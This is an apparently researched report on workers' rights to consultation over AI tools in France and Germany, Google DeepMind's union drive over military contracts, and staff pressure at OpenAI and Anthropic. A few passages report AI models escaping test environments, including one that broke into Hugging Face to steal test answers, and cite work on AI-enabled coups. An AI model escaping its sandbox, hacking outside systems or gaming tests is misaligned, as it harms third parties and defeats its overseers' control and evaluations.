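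The law firm CMS reads the Copilot decision narrowly. The council had argued that Copilot was a major change to working conditions, and in *Copilot 365 n'est pas un projet important*, CMS asks whether the council might have done better under the "new technologies" rule. Three months later, the Paris Court of Appeal read that rule broadly. According to Flichy Grangé's *Consultation with the Workers' Council before introducing AI technologies into the company* (2026), it did not matter that some of the media company's employees had already started using AI on their own. Unlike the Hamburg employer, the company had put its own assistant on the intranet.

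According to Semaine sociale Lamy, French judges let employers test a tool before consulting if the trial helps managers decide whether to adopt it, but not if it begins to install a system they have already chosen. In an earlier Paris case, a company called its new time-tracking platform a temporary experiment, but the judge required consultation because the company had already decided to introduce a system of that kind.

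### How long the tools stayed off

Judges issue these orders before the consultation finishes, so the rulings do not record how long each suspension lasted or whether the employer changed the tool afterward. The delay is easiest to estimate for CS Group, which paused its new software while it waited for the ruling. The ruling came 50 days after the hearing. If consultation took another month or two, the delay was probably about three or four months in total. The license for the old program had already expired.

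In the other cases, employees had often used the tools for a long time before a judge intervened. MedIAGen had been running for more than a year, much like Politico's Report-Builder. But French councils have an advantage over Politico's union because they can get a tool suspended within months of suing. The France Télévisions order came about four months after the council filed its case.

The French penalties are modest, well below those in the East Coast dockworkers' contract. CS Group faced €500 a day for failing to consult and another €500 a day for failing to suspend, each for up to 90 days. If it had ignored both orders, it would have owed at most €90,000, or about €40 for each of its 2,241 employees. A large company could afford to pay and ignore the orders, but it would be openly defying a court and giving the council reason to ask for more.

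### The EU's duty to inform workers

The European Union's AI Act will add a more limited right in every member state. Before using a "high-risk" AI system at work, an employer will have to inform the affected workers and their representatives. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, high-risk systems include software that filters job applications, monitors or evaluates workers, influences promotions and dismissals, or assigns tasks based on behavior or personal traits.

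This duty was due to begin on August 2, 2026, but in June the European Parliament voted by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to postpone the high-risk rules until standards and support were ready, according to its *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the change is in force and that the new date for workplace systems is December 2, 2027. The European Trade Union Confederation complained that the same package risked weakening "the few workplace references in the AI Act," as ActuIA's *HR Tools and Artificial Intelligence* reports.

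Shaping Tomorrow's *Europe Deferred Its Workplace-AI Rules to 2027* (2026) points out that the delay does not affect national consultation rights. It also says the AI Act requires employers to inform and consult workers, but the relevant article of the Act requires employers only to inform them. An employer could comply by giving notice shortly before launch, leaving workers no time to respond. The duty will matter most where employees have no works council. It would probably cover CS Group's skills software, because managers planned to use it in evaluations, but not a general writing assistant.

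### Whether consultation only delays

Employers complain that councils use these rights to obstruct. The law firm Luther writes that some German councils exercise codetermination for its own sake. The rules do make obstruction easy, because almost any software can in theory monitor someone, so a council can hold up a harmless program to win something unrelated. The employer also pays for the conciliation committee.

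The German union confederation, DGB, thinks works councils have too little power over AI. In *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2026), it writes that companies often introduce AI in problematic ways, and it calls for new codetermination rules.

The objection that consultation only delays deployment is stronger in France, where the employer can wait for a negative opinion and then proceed as planned. But much of the delay in the French cases came from employers' refusal to consult. If the insurer in Nanterre had begun consulting in January 2024, it could have finished by the end of March, even with an expert involved. Instead, it was under a suspension order more than a year later. A company that consults while it is still choosing a supplier may lose no time.

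A German council can change the terms of a deployment as well as its timing, because a conciliation committee's decision binds the employer. Studies that compare many workplaces would be needed to determine how often either country's system produces better tools, since court cases cannot show this.

### Effects on staff, not on the public

Both countries' rules concern how a technology affects employees. German employers must consult the works council about AI's "effects on the employees," and French judges consider working conditions. A German hospital's works council would have a right of codetermination over a sepsis alert as unreliable as the one in Michigan if the software recorded how quickly each nurse responded. If the software recorded nothing about the nurses but missed just as many patients, the council would probably have only the right to be consulted about how it changed their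 work.

Councils can sometimes raise public concerns as part of a complaint about work. France Télévisions' council argued that AI created uncertainty about the quality and ethics of the broadcaster's journalism, but the judge based the decision on how MedIAGen might affect employees. The environment is the one public concern that French law explicitly covers. An employer that consults its council about new technology must also consult it about the environmental consequences, which could include the electricity an AI system uses.

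German council members also have little freedom to warn the public. Even after they leave the council, they may not disclose trade secrets that they learned through their position and that the employer expressly marked as confidential. A member who learned from confidential test results that a product was unsafe could object inside the company, but the Works Constitution Act gives the council no right to publish the results.

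## Google: from Project Maven to the DeepMind union drive

In 2018 Google's American employees had neither a works council nor a union, but they persuaded the company to give up a military contract and promise not to build AI weapons. Google dropped the promise less than seven years later, and in April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI models on classified networks. Staff at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, are now seeking union recognition in London, partly to restore that promise. They mostly want to protect people outside the company, which British bargaining law does little to support.

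### Project Maven and the AI Principles

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. It wanted software that could pick out vehicles, people and buildings. Google supplied some of the technology, and most of its staff found out only in early 2018.

That spring, employees wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to cancel the contract and adopt a policy of never building "warfare technology." About 4,000 people signed, roughly 5 percent of the workforce, and about a dozen resigned. Google replied that the software only flagged images for a person to review. But on June 1 the head of its cloud business, Diane Greene, told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019.

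The employees had ended Google's part in Maven, though the company still finished the work it had agreed to do. The Pentagon continued the project with other contractors, including Palantir.

Losing the contract also cost Google little. According to leaked emails, Google's share of the first phase was about $15 million, roughly what its parent company, Alphabet, took in every hour that year. But the emails also included a forecast that the work could grow to $250 million a year, so managers may have thought they were giving up much more.

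Google published its AI Principles on June 7, 2018. It said it would not design or deploy AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Pichai added that Google would still work with the military on matters such as cybersecurity and training. That October, Google withdrew its bid for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would comply with the principles.

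Nobody outside Google could enforce the principles, and Google decided what they meant. In 2021 Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. Google has said that Nimbus is not aimed at military work involving weapons or intelligence, but Biddle (2026) writes in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that it provides advanced AI tools to Israel's military and top weapons manufacturers.

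### Dismissals and a minority union

Google became less tolerant of protest after Maven. In November 2019 it fired four employees who had been active in organizing, and accused them of breaking its data security rules. The employees called the firings retaliation. A year later the National Labor Relations Board's prosecutors issued a complaint accusing Google of unlawfully firing some of the activists it had dismissed in late 2019. In April 2024, after employees occupied offices in New York and California to protest against Nimbus, Google fired about 50 people. It said they had disrupted its workplaces, while the organizers said some of them had not taken part.

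In a similar dispute in London, an AI engineer handed out leaflets at DeepMind's offices about Google's work for the Israeli military and emailed colleagues urging them to unionize. According to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK AI engineer files legal claim against Google for alleged dismissal*, Google concluded after meetings with a manager that the engineer had resigned. The engineer denies this and is claiming unfair dismissal, and Google disputes the engineer's account. The case could matter to other employees because the engineer argues that the leaflets and emails were whistleblowing.

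In January 2021 a few hundred workers in North America launched the Alphabet Workers Union with help from the Communications Workers of America. It is a minority union, so it has members across the company but has not won recognition for the workforce as a whole, and Google has no general duty to bargain with it. Unlike most unions, it also admits contractors who work on Google's products but are paid by another company.

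In April 2023, contractors in Austin, Texas, who worked on YouTube Music through the outsourcing company Cognizant voted 41–0 to join the union. Google refused to bargain, saying that Cognizant was their employer. The NLRB ruled in January 2024 that both companies employed them and had to negotiate. Within two months, the contractors had lost their jobs before they could bargain. Google said that its contract with Cognizant had expired as scheduled.

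Many Google employees now worry more about their own jobs than they did in 2018. TechSpot's *Over 4,500 Google workers demand layoff protections* reports on a petition from July 2026. The petition drew about seven times as many signatures as that spring's letter against the Pentagon deal, which more than 600 employees signed, and it was also safer to sign under American labor law.

### From the weapons pledge to the Pentagon deal

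On February 4, 2025, Google removed from its AI Principles the list of uses it would not pursue. In a blog post explaining the change, Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote that democracies should lead in developing AI, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security. In the revised principles, Google still promises human oversight and respect for international law, but it no longer rules out weapons.

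The pledge had lasted six years and eight months, longer than the term of any AI clause the Hollywood or dockworkers' unions have won. But those unions' employers must keep their promises until the contract ends, while Google could change or drop its pledge at any time without anyone else's agreement.

Google had already been rebuilding its military business to compete with Amazon and Microsoft for defense cloud contracts, according to Alliance News' *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026). Nolan's *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (2026) reports that in late April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models inside classified networks for "any lawful purpose." Critics fear the deal could lead to autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, with few enforceable limits.

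Google's spokeswoman, Jenn Crider, said that the company was proud to support national security and that it still agreed nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without "appropriate human oversight." This policy statement doesn't mean that Google could stop the Pentagon from doing either. Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, wrote that Google "affirms it can't veto usage," according to Fortune (2026).

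Hassabis and Manyika's argument about democracies deserves an answer. Voters elect the governments that run armies. If a few thousand Google engineers could decide which weapons a country has, they would have a lot of power over people who never elected them. The protesters can reply that they are asking to decide only what they help the Pentagon build, not what it builds. They can also point out that a phrase like "any lawful purpose" leaves the limits to a government that can change the law or interpret it generously.

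Before the deal, some staff tried to change Google's position from inside. *Why I left Google DeepMind* describes a proposal its author sent to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff, but nothing came of it. Senior managers had insisted that Google would not sign. The author thinks the effort may have made the Pentagon hesitate, but considers the restrictions in the final contract even weaker than OpenAI's.

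Employees had less influence than in 2018. Current and former staff told Fortune that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened their bargaining power. The protest drew about 600 signatures, compared with 4,000 in 2018, although Alphabet's workforce had more than doubled. Google also had more to lose by refusing the Pentagon, which had made similar agreements with six other AI companies and had punished Anthropic for rejecting such terms.

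The new deal is also harder for individual employees to avoid contributing to. Engineers could refuse to work on Maven because it was a separate project with its own software. The Pentagon will now use versions of the same Gemini models that Google sells to everyone else. A researcher who makes Gemini better at reasoning or reading images is probably making it more useful to the military, without joining a military project.

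### The request for recognition

British unions had tried to organize Google before. In *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched*, Unite asked for bargaining over pay, hours and holidays, and cited the mass layoffs of 2023. The Central Arbitration Committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025) records an application from Unite and the Communication Workers Union (CWU) concerning Google UK. The DeepMind campaign involves the same two unions but began with an ethical complaint about the removal of the weapons pledge.

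In spring 2026, 98 percent of the CWU members at DeepMind who voted supported a request for recognition. Several news reports described this as a vote to unionize, but staff outside the union had no vote. On May 5 the two unions wrote to management. Staff wanted Google to:

- end the use of its AI by the US and Israeli militaries
- restore the pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms
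- create an independent body to oversee ethics
- let individual employees refuse to work on projects they consider immoral.

Google replied on May 19, the last day allowed. It declined voluntary recognition but offered talks through Acas, the public conciliation service. The Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) welcomed the offer. The unions had little choice but to accept, since a union that rejects an employer's offer of Acas talks can't apply for statutory recognition.

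Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) notes that the two sides could agree to extend talks beyond the usual 20 working days. The talks failed. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026) summarizes a WIRED account in which John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, said that Google had sent human resources staff who treated the meetings as "an administrative box-ticking exercise." Tom Hewett, a Google DeepMind spokesperson, said that the company had acted in good faith from the start.

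On November 12 the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the tribunal that can order an employer to recognize a union. The basic negotiating period had run out in mid-June, but waiting may have helped them, because new rules that took effect on October 30 gave unions earlier access to staff and stopped employers from diluting union support by hiring more people.

Reports differ on how many employees the union would represent. Bot Mutiny, following WIRED, gives about 1,000 people in "product-focused roles." *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) gives 1,200, which is also its figure for the whole London office. Steinhorn may be counting everyone in the office, while WIRED counts only the proposed bargaining unit. Google must give the committee a list of the workers concerned, which will provide an exact number.

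### How the application could lead to a ballot

The official guide, *Statutory Recognition*, sets out the stages. The committee can extend most of the time limits.

| Stage | Standard time | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | 10 working days | The committee checks that the unions have enough members and that no other union already bargains for the group |
| Bargaining unit | 20 working days to agree, then 10 for a ruling | The two sides or the committee settle which jobs the union would cover |
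| Notice of a ballot | 10 working days | The unions can still withdraw |
| Ballot | 20 working days | Staff vote in secret |
| Bargaining procedure | 30 working days to agree, then 20 with help | The two sides settle how they will negotiate |

If Google contests the bargaining unit and every stage takes its standard time, voting will end in late February 2027. The process could easily take longer. The CWU applied in May 2025 to represent staff at an Apple store in Cambridge, and the Central Arbitration Committee did not finally refuse the application until June 2026.

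As of December 1, 2026, the DeepMind ballot had not yet been held. The unions might not need one if more than half the bargaining unit has joined them. The Central Arbitration Committee's *CAC Annual Report 2025/26* (2026) records 11 ballots that year and 16 cases in which unions won recognition without one.

Organizers told Steinhorn that they hope for turnout above 50 percent. If 600 of 1,200 employees voted, 301 votes would win, whereas the old 40 percent rule would have required 480. If the unions lost, they could not apply again for the same group for three years.

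Some staff oppose the union. Hewett said Google had listened to them as well as to the organizers, but did not say how many there were or what they objected to. Steinhorn's sources say management argued at first that unions were undemocratic. A ballot would test both claims, since every employee in the unit could vote and Google would have to accept the result.

A rival union could also complicate the application. On November 2, Google agreed to let Prospect recruit members in its UK offices, which have more than 7,000 staff. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Prospect also wants recognition and a say over pay, flexible working and how Google introduces AI. Under the official guide, the committee cannot accept an application if another independent union already bargains for even one worker in the proposed unit. Google could block the DeepMind application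 by recognizing Prospect for some of the same staff before the committee accepts it. This is only a possibility, since Prospect was still trying to sign up enough members in early November.

### What Google would have to discuss

Statutory recognition guarantees bargaining only over pay, hours and holidays, so winning a ballot would not oblige Google to discuss its military contracts. Steinhorn writes that management is already using this argument against the organizers. Steinhorn spoke only to union supporters, but Google has described the request in similar terms. In May a spokesperson said the company had declined to bargain "on pay, hours and holiday," according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026).

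Management is probably right about the law. If Google refused to meet the union over pay, a court could order it to follow the bargaining procedure. If Google refused to talk about the Pentagon, the court could do nothing. The union would have to get its ethical demands in other ways:

| Demand | Must Google bargain over it? | Most promising route |
|---|---|---|
| Right to refuse projects | Probably not | Agreement on job duties, backed by a possible strike |
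| Independent ethics body | No | Voluntary agreement |
| New weapons pledge | No | Publicity |
| End to US and Israeli military use | No | Publicity and the threat of resignations |

The union could still offer to drop a pay demand in return for a right to refuse military work. If 1,000 employees earn an average of £200,000, for example, an extra 3 percent would cost Google £6 million a year. Granting the right instead might cost Google less, as long as few people used it. Members would have to be willing to give up money for a principle, and the ballot won't show how many are.

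A right to refuse also suits British law better than the other demands do, because it fits easily into each worker's employment contract. A promise about Google's choice of customers would be harder to fit into those contracts, and an employee would have trouble enforcing it in court if Google broke it.

But a right to refuse would protect employees' consciences better than it would protect the public. If a project needs ten engineers and 100 have the right skills, Google could still staff it after 90 refused. The right would also have to cover work on Gemini itself to have much effect on the Pentagon deal, and Google would be far less likely to agree to that.

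An ethics body could do more, depending on its powers. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that staff might regain influence through a seat on the company's ethics reviews, or even on Alphabet's board. DeepMind's history suggests that a seat is not enough. When Hassabis sold the company to Google, he sought safety guarantees that would not depend on trust, then settled for being included in discussions of safety issues. Transformer's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind Pentagon deal then quit* argues that his inclusion did not prevent the contracts. A staff ethics body would need the power to block a project, or at least to publish its objections. Health workers at Kaiser Permanente did not get either power for their joint task force on AI.

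### Sofia Liguori and the non-disparagement clause

Publicity has already had some effect. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on AI that could route electricity through the grid more efficiently. According to Biddle, she began to doubt the company when she learned about Nimbus. Liguori, who had been part of the union campaign, stopped working the day after Google announced the Pentagon deal, using sick leave and vacation.

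She resigned in October 2026. In a letter to colleagues, she urged them to "stay human" and wrote that she no longer expected DeepMind's technology to benefit society overall. She told Steinhorn she was worried about military contracts that did not require enough human oversight of decisions to kill, which automated systems can make within seconds.

Liguori also published DeepMind's employment contract for researchers, which includes a non-disparagement clause barring them for life from sharing negative opinions about the company. She found no clause as restrictive at the other frontier labs she looked at. In November, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) described growing frustration in the London office over such terms.

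Under British law, these clauses can't stop a worker from blowing the whistle on matters such as a crime or a danger to health and safety. But that protection covers information about wrongdoing, and an employee who simply thinks Google should not sell AI to armies has none to report. So the clause is most likely to silence the kind of moral criticism that started the union drive.

Steinhorn reports that Google is looking to amend the lifelong clauses, including in existing contracts. If it does, this will be the campaign's first concrete gain, won before union recognition and on a subject outside pay, hours and holidays. The change would also make later protests easier, because former employees could describe what they had seen and say what they thought of it.

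Publicity can also embarrass Google into a new pledge, as it did in 2018, but the new pledge would have the same weakness, because Google could drop it once attention moved elsewhere. One researcher told Nolan that staff had never had very direct leverage and had worked by "making the cost to continue these controversial projects high enough." By that reasoning, staff need a permanent organization that can renew the pressure each time, and a union with paid officials is better at that than an open letter.

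### What a strike could do

The CWU could ballot its members for a strike even without recognition. Under the trade dispute rules, a strike for the right to refuse assignments would be more likely to be lawful than one only to cancel the Pentagon contract.

The campaign has also discussed "research strikes," in which staff would stop working on core products such as Gemini, a general-purpose model that the military uses. But employees who did this without a lawful ballot would break their contracts and could lose their protection against unfair dismissal.

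Liguori thinks a strike would hurt because AI systems need constant maintenance and researchers are hard to replace. Steinhorn writes that DeepMind worries so much about losing staff that it has had no layoffs in years. But Gemini would keep answering questions on the first day of a walkout, and Google could ask its engineers in California to maintain it. DeepMind would lose research time rather than immediate sales, and the damage might not show until a rival released a better model months later. A strike would therefore have to be long to cost Google much.

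Workers can also threaten to quit. The heise online article *Google pays AI employees to do nothing for a year* reports that some DeepMind staff in Britain are barred from joining a competitor for up to a year after they leave, though Google pays them during that time. The pay makes it easier to resign on principle, but the restriction means that Google loses a researcher without immediately strengthening a competitor.

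Organizers told Steinhorn that they want to unionize now, before companies can claim that automation has made researchers replaceable as well. New York's printers had the same reason to settle in 1974, when the Times still needed them. The DeepMind staff's skills are still scarce, but the staff may not have a recognized union until well into 2027, and AI could be doing more of their work by then.

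## OpenAI, Anthropic and their rivals: staff pressure without a union

In November 2023, OpenAI's staff, who had no union, made the board reinstate the chief executive it had fired less than five days earlier. Employees of OpenAI and its rivals have since written open letters about secrecy, military contracts and the pace of AI development, with much less effect. The 2023 revolt is an awkward precedent for relying on workers to restrain AI companies, because the staff defeated the board that was supposed to restrain OpenAI.

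### How OpenAI's staff beat its board

At the time, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI. Its directors had a duty to pursue the nonprofit's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, even if investors lost money. On November 17, four of the six directors fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them and gave little further explanation.

By the following Monday, most of the staff had signed a letter demanding that the directors reinstate Altman and resign. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. They threatened to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had promised jobs to all of them. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed even though he had voted to fire Altman. Altman returned on the night of November 21, and three of the four directors who had fired him left the board.

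Few unions have been able to make such a strong threat. Strikers usually want their old jobs back, but these employees could leave for good and continue the same work together at Microsoft, which already had rights to much of OpenAI's technology. The directors might have been left running a company with almost no staff. Microsoft's offer also made signing much less risky.

The staff had money at stake too. OpenAI was about to let them sell shares at a company valuation of roughly $86 billion, and the sale looked doubtful without Altman. Many were also loyal to him or feared that the company would collapse. It is impossible to tell from the signatures how much each motive mattered.

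People still disagree about whether the board was right to fire Altman. A law firm that reviewed the firing for OpenAI attributed it to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety. Helen Toner, a director who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Either way, the directors could not dismiss the chief executive without the staff's consent. No one yet knows whether the staff would use the same power to stop a dangerous product.

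### Exit agreements and the "right to warn"

The next dispute was about what employees could say after they left. OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign with nearly $2 million at stake, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026). OpenAI backed down after the press reported on the agreements.

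In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 others published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence." Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI, and two were from Google DeepMind. They asked AI companies to stop banning criticism over risks, to give staff an anonymous way to reach directors and regulators, and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed. The Hill quotes their complaint that ordinary whistleblower laws "focus on illegal activity," while many of the dangers they feared involved no lawbreaking.

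Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the group for offering few details. The signatories could blame confidentiality agreements, but without examples the letter gave managers little to answer.

Lawmakers have since met some of these demands. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It also bans contracts that stop certain employees from reporting dangers to the authorities. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the act protects any employee who reports that the company has broken the law, for example by misleading the public about its safety measures. But when the danger breaks no law, the act protects only staff whose job includes dealing with critical safety incidents.

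The danger must also be large enough to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. LawAI notes that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify.

The European Union's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026, though some countries may be slow to apply the change. According to Koivula and Koch, it protects contractors, job applicants and former workers as well as employees. It also protects people who go to the press, if the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. But the whistleblower has to suspect a breach of EU law, and it is unclear whether the directive covers risks from an AI system that a company uses only internally.

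Here is how the two laws would probably treat four invented reports:

| Report | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| A safety researcher warns the attorney general or an EU regulator that a model could help make a weapon that kills hundreds | Protected | Protected if it suggests a breach of the AI Act |
| A salesperson gives the same warning, and the company has broken no law | Probably not protected | Probably not protected |
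| A contractor reports that the company hid a serious incident | Probably not protected | Protected if it suggests a breach of the AI Act |
| An engineer tells a newspaper about a lawful military contract | Not protected | Not protected |

California's legislators dropped contractors from the bill in late amendments, according to a State Assembly analysis. LawAI considers this a serious gap because AI companies often hire contractors to test their models for dangers.

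California fines companies at most $10,000 per violation for retaliating against a whistleblower. SB 53's strictest rules apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a company of that size takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes. A lawsuit would be a stronger deterrent, because the employee can win damages and the company has to prove it had another reason for its actions.

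There is still no equivalent federal law. LegisLetter's *S. 1792* shows that the AI Whistleblower Protection Act went to a Senate committee in May 2025 and lists no later action.

Retaliation is hard to prove under any of these laws. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said her objections had nothing to do with the firing and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that such a case sends a message to everyone still at the company, whatever the real reason for the firing. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) cited further firings at OpenAI that autumn as a warning against self-regulation.

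Even a well-protected whistleblower can only inform the authorities, who then decide whether to act. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its AI agents had escaped from test environments. Staff reports are now more likely to matter, because the office that receives them is willing to sue an AI company.

### "We Will Not Be Divided"

Whistleblower laws offer almost no protection to employees who object to a lawful contract, as some did in early 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was trying to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons in its negotiations with the Pentagon. The Pentagon insisted on "all lawful" uses and was pressing Google and OpenAI to accept the same terms.

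On February 26, employees of Google and OpenAI published a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided," urging their own leaders to refuse as well. The employees argued that the Pentagon was playing the companies off against each other, which could work only if nobody knew where the others stood, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*.

The plan depended on the Pentagon having no other supplier, which was already doubtful. Elon Musk's xAI had recently accepted the Pentagon's terms, although Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* reports that few saw its Grok model as a full replacement for Claude.

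About 200 people signed on the first day, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* later put the total at almost a thousand. Most worked at Google. When a little over 450 had signed, only about 50 to 60 were from OpenAI, probably no more than 1 or 2 percent of its staff, compared with more than 90 percent in 2023. The letter contained no threat to strike or resign.

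That evening Altman told staff in a memo that OpenAI had the same red lines as Anthropic but that he still hoped for a deal with the Pentagon. He got one within hours of Anthropic's talks collapsing. Nolan (2026) writes in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* that OpenAI seemed to have accepted terms that Anthropic had rejected. The government canceled Anthropic's contracts and labeled the company a "supply-chain risk."

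A few days later OpenAI amended its contract to rule out intentional surveillance of Americans, and Altman admitted that the company had rushed the deal. The amendment is the clearest change that followed the protest, but staff can claim only part of the credit, because customers and outside critics had also objected and Altman had named surveillance as a red line before the deal.

OpenAI kept the contract after Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its hardware and robotics work, resigned. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization "deserved more deliberation than they got."

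In March, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the government. They signed in a personal capacity. The brief defended a company's freedom to turn down the government, rather than an employee's freedom to turn down their employer. Dean was still Google's chief scientist when it signed its own Pentagon deal in April.

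### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a test. A week later, on July 28, 1,134 employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier." They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could slow down automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

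By August 4 the statement had more than 1,300 signatures, according to *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), from Congressman Josh Gottheimer's office. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* used LinkedIn's staff numbers to calculate that about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's.

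Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were among the signatories, and both companies endorsed the statement. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

This support made the statement more newsworthy, but it also makes it weak evidence that staff can check their managers. Showing that they can requires a case in which staff and management want different things and management gives way. "Pacing the Frontier" asked nothing of the companies, and the tools it called for would restrain their competitors as well.

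The endorsements are weak evidence that lab staff have real power over their managers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that they do. Managers who faced powerful staff would endorse a statement like this 95 percent of the time. Managers with nothing to fear from their staff would still endorse it 80 percent of the time, because they risk little by doing so. The endorsement should then raise the observer's estimate only from 50 percent to 54. Google's withdrawal from Project Maven in 2018 was much stronger evidence. If managers with nothing to fear would have given up such a contract only 10 percent of the time, and those facing powerful staff 95 percent of the time, the estimate would rise from 50 percent to 90.

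Staff at OpenAI may have persuaded their managers before anything became public. That seems less likely at Anthropic, which had already called in early June for a way to pause AI development. An executive's signature may also help staff later, since they can quote it if the company opposes a law that would do what the statement asked. Some researchers evidently wanted more than a signature, as International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026) reported in October that researchers at both companies were seeking a bigger say on safety.

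The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky criticized the statement, writing that the companies "could just stop," as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories answer that a company that stops alone will lose to one that doesn't. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that phrases such as "may need" understated the danger. The mild wording probably explains why so many people signed, including those who did not want a pause.

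OpenAI's conduct that summer gives some support to both Sinofsky and the signatories. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face break-in the company paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks, which shows it could stop when it wanted to. In August it put extra security restrictions on its Astra model. Computing for Astra-class models fell by 59 percent in the following week, but work on other models used about 85 percent of the freed computing. A pause that covers one model may therefore slow a company down very little, and work at other companies could offset a pause at one company in the same way. OpenAI attributes these measures to the break-in and to Astra's hacking abilities, and does not mention any demand from staff.

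### Scarce skills, shares and loyalty

Lab employees have advantages over most workers who have bargained over machines. Few people can do their jobs, and rivals will hire them at once. But they only put pressure on a company if enough of them threaten to withdraw their labor, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023. If 3 percent of employees sign a letter that makes no threat, the company can work as usual.

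Rival employers make it easy to leave on principle. Amodei left OpenAI and started Anthropic. But departures can weaken the opposition inside a company. Suppose 20 of a lab's 100 researchers would refuse to work on a dangerous project. If 15 of them leave in protest, only 5 of the remaining 85 would refuse, or about 6 percent.

Owning shares can make employees more or less willing to put pressure on their company. A private company usually decides when staff can sell, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with it. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. Once Anthropic's employees can sell their shares, many will be able to afford to resign, but those who keep them will have more to lose from a slowdown. If a long pause cut the share price by a quarter, an employee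 with $4 million in shares would lose $1 million, probably far more than a crane operator would lose in a strike.

Secrecy makes lab employees valuable as witnesses, since outsiders may not know that a model exists until the company announces it. But secrecy also limits what each employee can see. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI encrypted the unreleased model involved and restricted researchers' access to it. This was a sensible precaution against another break-in, but a company that kept more of its research this way would have fewer employees able to notice a problem.

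Many people join these companies because they believe in the mission, and a stated mission gives them something to hold managers to. But the same belief can keep them from acting. An employee who thinks that AI is dangerous and that their employer is the most careful developer has a reason not to do anything that would help a less careful one. "Pacing the Frontier" makes nearly the same argument on behalf of its signatories' companies.

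### If AI does the research

This leverage depends on the companies needing their researchers, and that need may shrink each year. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that people who want to seize power have always needed the cooperation of many others, who could refuse. AI that can do their work would remove this obstacle. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, argues more broadly that institutions serve people partly because they depend on human labor. On this view, an AI company that automates its research loses some of the employees who could have refused to cooperate.

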